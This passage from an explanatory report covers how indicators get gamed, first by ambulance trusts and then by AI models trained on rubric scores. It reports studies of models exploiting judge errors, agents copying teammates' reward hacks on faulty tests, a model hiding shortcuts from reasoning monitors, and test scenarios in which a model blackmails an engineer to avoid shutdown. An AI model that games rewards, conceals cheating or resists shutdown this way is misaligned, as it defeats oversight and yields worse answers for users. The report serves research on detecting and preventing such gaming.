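High stakes, sharp thresholds, self-reported data and weak auditing recur in these cases. Researchers chose most of the cases because someone already suspected gaming, so the cases do not show how often institutions with the same features behave honestly. The evidence is stronger for some features than for others.

The Chicago study gives the best evidence on how stakes affect cheating, because cheating varied with incentives within one school system. The ambulance comparison is weaker evidence because, although it shows that English trusts responded more to the target than Welsh ones did, nobody searched equally hard for altered times in Wales. The spikes at exactly eight minutes are hard to explain except as a response to the threshold. The four-hour target produced a similar spike, but mostly by changing when patients left.

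LSE's summary advises using targets with sanctions where the measure is hard to manipulate, and gives ambulance response times as an example. The example is odd because Bevan and Hamblin found that around a third of English trusts had altered those times. A response time is easy to define, but trusts operated the clocks, classified the calls and reported the results themselves. *Doing Business* shows that moving the data to a central body is not enough to prevent manipulation if that body's managers also have an interest in the result.

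Weak auditing allowed gaming to continue after people knew about it. Inspectors named Wiltshire's ambulance service among the worst offenders in 2003. Its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership. A national audit in 2006 found inaccurate response times at six of the 31 English trusts, but only after whistle-blowers at one of them contacted the health service's fraud investigators.

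## Gaming of rubrics and tests by AI models

Ambulance staff rewrote response times knowingly, but an AI model can learn to game a score without intending to, because training makes whatever scored well more likely to happen again. Developers increasingly train models on rubric scores, so if a mistake in the judge or the rubric rewards some behavior, the model can learn to repeat it.

### Training against a rubric

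Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or a program that has to pass some tests. No such check exists for a reply to a worried patient, so developers can use a rubric instead. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge model decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets.
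3. The weighted score, calculated by the same rule as in MoReBench, becomes the answer's reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version of the last step, the size of each adjustment depends on the answer's *advantage*:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

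If four drafts of a message to the patient score 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, the last has an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. The model improves if the last draft really is better, but if the judge scored it 0.4 too high, training reinforces whatever caused the error just as strongly.

The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied give only a single overall score, so it is hard to tell why a score is wrong. With a rubric, researchers can check which criteria the judge credited.

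### A weak judge and a strong judge

The most detailed study of this kind comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

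Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the *exploitation rate*:

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the newly credited criteria have weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the whole panel rejects one of weight 3 and one of weight 2, the rate is 50%.

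| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A judge with 83% agreement can still be inadequate for training, because that figure was measured on answers the model gave before training, and training then favours the kinds of answer that the judge overrates. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers used the weak judge to train models two and four times as large on the medical questions.

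However, the exploitation rate can rise just because the model's real gains slow down. Suppose that between two checks the judge wrongly starts to credit criteria worth 40 points, while the model really starts to meet criteria worth 60. The rate is 40%. If the model's real gains later fall to 20 points between checks while the judge's new errors are still worth 40, the rate rises to 67%.

The rewards are therefore better evidence. On the medical questions, the weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training, but the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model's score on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors, similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then fell to 0.28. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that the model lost a quarter of its gain, but by their figures it lost about a fifth.) With the strong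 judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The panel also consists of AI models, which matters most for the results with the strong judge. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, the panel's members matched the experts' verdicts with F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. The strong training judge scored 80, so it was about as accurate as the panel. When the two disagree, the panel may be wrong, so it is unclear how many of the judge's credits that the panel rejected were really errors. The weak judge scored 74 to 76, which supports the claim that it was worse. The researchers also ran each of the four main settings only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

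### A warning sign that needs no judge

Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the model in training. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable the same model would find those answers without it:

Gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

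The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. If the gap stops closing, the developer should consider ending training. In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. On the medical questions with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250, but the weak judge's score gave no reason to stop.

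In this check, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score reached by training it with the weak judge. It could meet most of the criteria once it knew what they were. This fits Zhu and Lazar's argument that a low rubric score may show only that a model did not guess which points the rubric's writer wanted.

### Three kinds of judge error

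In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judges gave credit that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these cases into three groups. The examples below apply the groups to the worried patient.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Names the warning symptoms and says where to go | A reply that only names the symptoms |
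| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the patient should avoid alcohol | A reply that only says to avoid it |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Says that the clinic should repeat the test | A reply that discusses liver tests in general |

The most common specific error, about a third of the total, was passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The judges did this despite instructions to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part. Splitting such criteria in two, as the reviewers of MoReBench had to do, would prevent this error.

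The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of marking with rubrics, not the blind spots of one model. This may be right, but AI models wrote the descriptions of the errors and sorted them, so some of the similarity could come from how those models describe mistakes.

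### Higher scores for worse answers

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly cannot make up for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained by the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

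| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

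Rubric writers can list the facts a good reply should contain much more easily than all the ways a reply can mislead or ramble. The result is what the multitask model of pay predicts when an employer rewards only some of the qualities that matter: effort shifts toward those qualities and away from the rest.

However, the instructions for the judges without rubrics favoured short answers. They asked the judges to rate conciseness, and said that an answer listing many items with several mistakes should score below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than the share of claims that were wrong, so a long answer would get a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they amount to another short rubric, and the 78.4% figure partly depends on it. Doctors who compared the answers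 without knowing which model wrote them would provide better evidence.

The decline also varied in size. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the questions in the table. HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues note, cannot explain the smaller fall, because neither the training nor these ratings used HealthBench's rubrics. A stronger training judge also reduced the decline. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

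Nobody has yet shown that the shortage of negative criteria caused the decline. Researchers could test this by adding such criteria and repeating the training, which Mahmoud and colleagues list as a next step.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A different way to study gaming is to create the judge's error deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one judge to score the answers normally and another to look for a single irrelevant feature. The reward was:

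Reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. Wang and colleagues tested each one on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. They looked for the point where the two scores diverged and the feature became common among high-scoring answers.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. On the instruction tasks, this began at about step 116 for certain words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The model did not learn to bless users on the instruction tasks or to use the rewarded format on HealthBench, perhaps because it did these things too rarely by chance for training to reinforce them.

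A feature tended to spread sooner if it was already common in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 training steps with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. Gaming began by step 116 in the three settings where the ratio was above 0.9, and at step 301 or later in the other three. Six settings are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training first rewards good answers, along with any features they share. Developers may therefore need to watch most closely for features usually found in good answers, such as a sympathetic tone.

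Gaming reduced performance on the tasks the model trained for, compared with training without a planted bias. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training with the bonus for certain words raised it to 44.4. A model can therefore game its reward and improve at the same time, as English hospitals did with the four-hour target.

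The planted bonus makes the cause of gaming much clearer than in the Scale AI study. The bonus is also unusually large, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its normal score was above 0.5. Real judges' biases may be smaller and harder to find. The normal score also came from an AI judge, so it would reflect any biases that judge already had.

### Rubrics that reward a made-up answer

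Writing thousands of rubrics by hand is slow, so developers often have AI models write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks where the supplied evidence does not support the answer the question demands, and where answering honestly means saying so.

One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain findings about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials, and another 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty. An answer that confidently gave 0.0% scored 100, while an honest explanation of why nobody could calculate the figure scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, so the rubric was at fault.

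Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Claude Opus 5 checked its own answer against a *certificate*, a list of what the evidence does and does not allow. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the designed answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

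On 150 of the tasks, between 8% and 26% of rubrics were exploited in this way, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks selected for their difficulty, the lowest rate for any model was 36%. None of the rubrics based on the certificates were exploited on those 45 tasks. A rubric can therefore resist the attack, but the comparison favours the certificate-based rubrics, because the final check used the same certificates and rubric writers normally have no such document.

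Exploitation rates also depend heavily on the model and settings used in the final check for violations. Qin and colleagues changed only this check, keeping the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, and found rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% with three versions of the check. All three flagged 15 answers in common, so some rubrics clearly failed, but the total number of failures is very uncertain.

The attacking model had access to the rubric, whereas a model in training usually has access only to the effects of its rewards. The study therefore shows that the faults exist, but it doesn't measure how often training would lead a model to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with at least some faults, since their model had no access to the rubrics during training.

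### Training on a test of values

Developers can also weaken a test by training a model on cases that resemble it. Anthropic uses fictional scenarios to test whether its Claude models will act unethically to achieve a goal. In one, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The construct is the model's general tendency to behave well, and the indicator is how often it misbehaves in a few such scenarios.

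In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and averaged its results across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
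| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More cases with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored almost the same on the test but differed in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice did best of those compared on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour, although its training examples looked much less like the test.

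The test had been useful because it sampled situations the model had not been trained on, and training on similar cases removed that advantage. This happened even though the training examples showed good behaviour and nobody cheated in the usual sense. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They think it is sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick, where the test covers most of what the developer cares about.

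Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

Other training also generalised. Training on documents about Anthropic's *constitution*, its statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to be about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that reasons and descriptions of character teach more than examples of correct behaviour alone. The quality of the answers in the advice data also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit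 the constitution better, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

The audits are also indicators, and the company that trained the models designed the audits. They are more informative than the original test because this training did not target them, but they could lose that advantage if developers started choosing training data based on audit results. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

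### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. The number of shortcuts a model mentions is then an indicator of how many it takes. Google analysed what happens to this indicator when training directly targets the reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from an existing small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

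If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of cheating, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and about 46 of the later 126, roughly a fourfold increase. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the relevant words fell by 61%, so it may also have discussed each shortcut more briefly. Anyone who counted only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen steeply.

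In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the amount of such language stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the decrease. But this is a single small run, and Google had to infer from the solutions which shortcuts the model had taken. Baker and colleagues found a similar effect in earlier research from 2025, which Vaid summarises in a study of AI teams. When developers rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor, the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

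### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bevan and Hood warned that honest managers may start gaming if they see others rewarded for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar idea in 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents, each a single run of a model that can take actions such as opening files. Each agent was asked to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept a failed test.

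The results below come from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, before there was any work to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

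Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because they take it as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. Identical code spread much more when it was labelled as accepted in the record, which is good evidence for permission. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which suggests that the method matters too. Catching a cheat may therefore not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

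Cheating carried over to new work only in some settings. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

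Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts by itself in real teams of agents.

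*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Vaid's experiments are a reason to measure cheating in teams as well, because the model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone almost always cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

### Choosing which score to publish

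Developers can raise a score without changing how any model behaves, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. On the website Chatbot Arena, people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a lead in score corresponds to a probability of winning a comparison:

Probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

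*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. Submitting several versions also produced gains in experiments on the real site, even when the models were identical or nearly so.

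This is the same effect as picking the best of many drafts. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. The rest is luck, which does not help people who use the model. Readers of the leaderboard cannot separate the two unless they know how many versions the company tested. Companies that could test only one version were also at a disadvantage, however good their model was.

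The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study when it appeared, but the criticism has continued. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats the findings and adds that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how well a model handles long and consequential tasks. This problem is separate from selective testing. If companies had to publish the score of every version they tested, readers could allow for luck, but users could still vote for a fluent wrong answer.

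## Making indicators harder to game

Most remedies for gaming address only some kinds of failure, so an institution needs to know which kind it faces before choosing a remedy.

### Four ways to loosen the link

David Manheim helped to classify the types of Goodhart effect. His later paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), discusses four strategies that make it harder to earn a reward by using a particular trick.

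| Strategy | Example in the clinic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nurses do not see the rubric | They cannot learn from it or challenge it |
| Randomisation | The clinic draws lots each month for the weights | Rewards seem arbitrary, and random weights reflect importance less well |
| Diversification | The clinic adds patient interviews to the rubric scores | Nurses find it harder to know what to concentrate on, and each new measure has its own loopholes |
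| Specifying the measure afterwards | Managers set the weights after seeing the month's replies | Feedback comes late, and managers can favour their friends |

Diversification fails if the same trick works on every measure. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects does nothing about pupils who cheat in tests. Manheim would leave only part of a measure, such as the weights, to be decided afterwards by somebody not directly involved. If nurses know that the clinic may discard any measure that people have gamed, they have less reason to game one.

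Secret criteria tend not to stay secret, because people work out the standard from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for measures that an institution uses once and replaces, like an exam paper. A nurse who loses pay under a secret rubric also cannot tell whether the rubric is reasonable or whether the rater applied it correctly. This seems a decisive reason not to hide the criteria when jobs or pay depend on them. The clinic could instead publish the criteria and weights but not say which replies it will score. Nurses could then no longer save their effort for the scored replies, though they could still paste the same list of symptoms into every reply.

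The objection to secrecy is weaker for an AI model in training, but secrecy also gives less protection. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw the rubrics used to score them, but still learned to exploit them because they could learn enough about the rubrics from their rewards.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies randomisation to AI training by removing a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion, such as adding a tidy summary to seem "well-organized", then adds nothing to the reward on the many steps where that criterion is removed.

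They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. These scores had no effect on the training. The middle columns below give their averages late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best score at any step without dropout |
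|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |

The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best. At 60%, the larger medical model scored 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

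The 3-point gain disappeared when Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the run, and the model scored 23.1, the same as without dropout. They ran nearly every other setting only once. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because they are mostly larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropout also slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping training at the best point in the last column would have given a better result than any of the late averages with dropout. But finding that point requires regular checks by a judge that costs 20 times as much, so dropout is most useful to developers who cannot afford those checks.

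Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three on only 12.5% of steps. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, although ordinary dropout did better in an earlier pair of runs in one of the six settings. Neither version can add a missing criterion to the rubric, or correct a judge that scores long answers higher on every criterion.

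### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing and vague criteria are the target of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*. Their system, RubricArmor, simulates exploitation of a rubric and repairs it before any training starts:

1. An attacker model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. One model confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another that the defect is real.
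3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France had no criterion for location, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia received full marks.

The researchers tested rubrics by checking whether they gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so for 77.1% of pairs on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer.

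Three small models were then trained on rubrics from RubricArmor and several rival methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the comparisons measured the quality of the trained models' answers, not how often they exploited a rubric. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the criteria. It also cannot find a defect that none of its models recognises.

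People can do the same exercise by hand. Manheim calls it *pre-gaming* and warns against closing every loophole by dictating exact methods, because staff then cannot adapt their methods to the case.

### Essentials and faults

Most rubrics give far more credit for including good things than for leaving out bad ones. They also usually add up the points, so a model can make up for missing something essential by adding easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests remedies for both problems on medical questions. A model trained on an ordinary weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria doctors had written for the case.

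In the table below, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctors' criteria that training never rewarded.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
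| Groups rewritten as single descriptions | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A *failure clause* cancels a group's credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. This is some evidence that a shortage of negative criteria explains only a small part of the decline. However, the clauses did penalise particular faults. Adding a needless, risky medical test to an answer lowered the reward by 5.8 points under the final design but made almost no difference under the weighted sum.

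Even with the best design, the model scored far lower on appropriateness than it had at the start, partly because it could still earn credit in one group by adding material while failing another. An AI judge produced both scores, so doctors might judge the size of the loss differently.

Grouping does not help if the judge gives credit when the required content is entirely missing. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice in such cases. An indicator such as "shows concern for safety" invites this error more than "says where to go if the patient's eyes turn yellow". *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) identifies another form of gaming, which a rising total score conceals, and proposes balancing the rubric's dimensions against one another.

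### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Adding more checks is a natural response to claims that slip past one. If check k catches a share sₖ of false claims and the checks are independent, the share that escapes all three is:

Share escaping = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃)

Three independent checks that each catch half of gaming attempts let through 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses the same calculation to set an upper limit on gaming by AI agents, assuming that the checks are independent and that getting caught does not benefit the agent.

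Suppose instead that 40% of false claims are of a kind that no check can detect. Each check still catches half of all false claims if it catches five sixths of the other 60%.

| Relation between the checks | Escaping three checks | Escaping ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 40% of false claims invisible to all | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Identical | 50% | 50% |

Gaming makes the blind spot worse, because people and models that learn which false claims go undetected will make more of them. Adding checks also increases the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, three independent checks will together wrongly flag about 14%.

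Wang and colleagues model an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and averaging the scores of a panel of judges cannot remove a bias that they all share. Related models are likely to share biases because they learn from similar text by similar methods.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is:

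Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many items, so some shared errors may have been defensible readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

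Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. For the clinic, a doctor could read the patient's record while somebody else phones the patient. A third judge model reading the same reply would probably add less.

### Random audits

Random audits make it risky to falsify records, even when the clinic checks only some of them. Suppose a false entry earns a nurse £10, the clinic audits 5% of entries, and an audit always exposes a false one. If a nurse who is caught loses the £10 and also pays a penalty, the penalty must be more than £190 for cheating to lose money on average. If the clinic audits half the entries, a penalty of just over £10 is enough.

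Field experiments show that audits can change behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. It measured missing spending by comparing what villages reported spending with engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little average effect. Because the audits became certain, the experiment does not show how well auditing a small random sample of projects would work.

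Auditors can have a reason to cheat too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. According to the research funder 3ie, their experiment covered 473 plants and placed 233 of them in a reformed system, where auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies re-checked some of the auditors' reports, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus.

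The reformed auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions. The reform changed several things at once, so its overall effect is clearer than the effect of each part. For the clinic, it suggests that a company selling chatbots should not choose or pay the doctors who review them. But an audit only protects the accuracy of the record. It would confirm that a nurse listed twelve symptoms, but not that ten of them were useless.

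### A measure that earns nothing

An institution can detect that kind of failure by holding back a second measure and rewarding nobody for it. The doctors' criteria served this purpose in the medical experiment. Without them, the researchers would have seen coverage rise by 5.5 points but missed the 28-point fall in appropriateness. Jacob and Levitt's supervised retests in Chicago worked in a similar way.

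It is hard to keep a held-back measure unrewarded. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers found useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems, but that was later used to grade teachers and schools. A milder version of this problem occurs when developers use a held-back test to decide when to stop training. They then need another test, which played no part in that decision, for the final result. A held-back measure also cannot reveal an omission if it leaves out the same thing as the rewarded measure.

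### Weaker rewards and lotteries

Reducing the reward tied to an indicator discourages every kind of gaming, and fixed pay is the extreme case. A less drastic option is to reward people for reaching a standard, with nothing extra for exceeding it. But Manheim notes that people may relax once they reach the standard, and that a limit can turn into a target, as when airlines schedule crews close to the maximum legal hours.

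AI developers can weaken optimisation by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning much.

A lottery among candidates above a threshold weakens the incentive to raise a score that already exceeds it. If ten people are in the draw for a grant, each has a one-in-ten chance, and a higher score adds nothing. When the scores are informative, a lottery selects worse candidates on average than choosing the top scorer. In the earlier example of choosing among 100 drafts, the top-scoring draft has an expected quality of 1.77, compared with about 1.2 for one drawn at random from the top ten. If the very highest scores come mainly from rare, large errors, a lottery may work better. Candidates still have a reason to game the threshold, and the rubric's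 scores may be wrong for everyone above it.

### Retiring a measure

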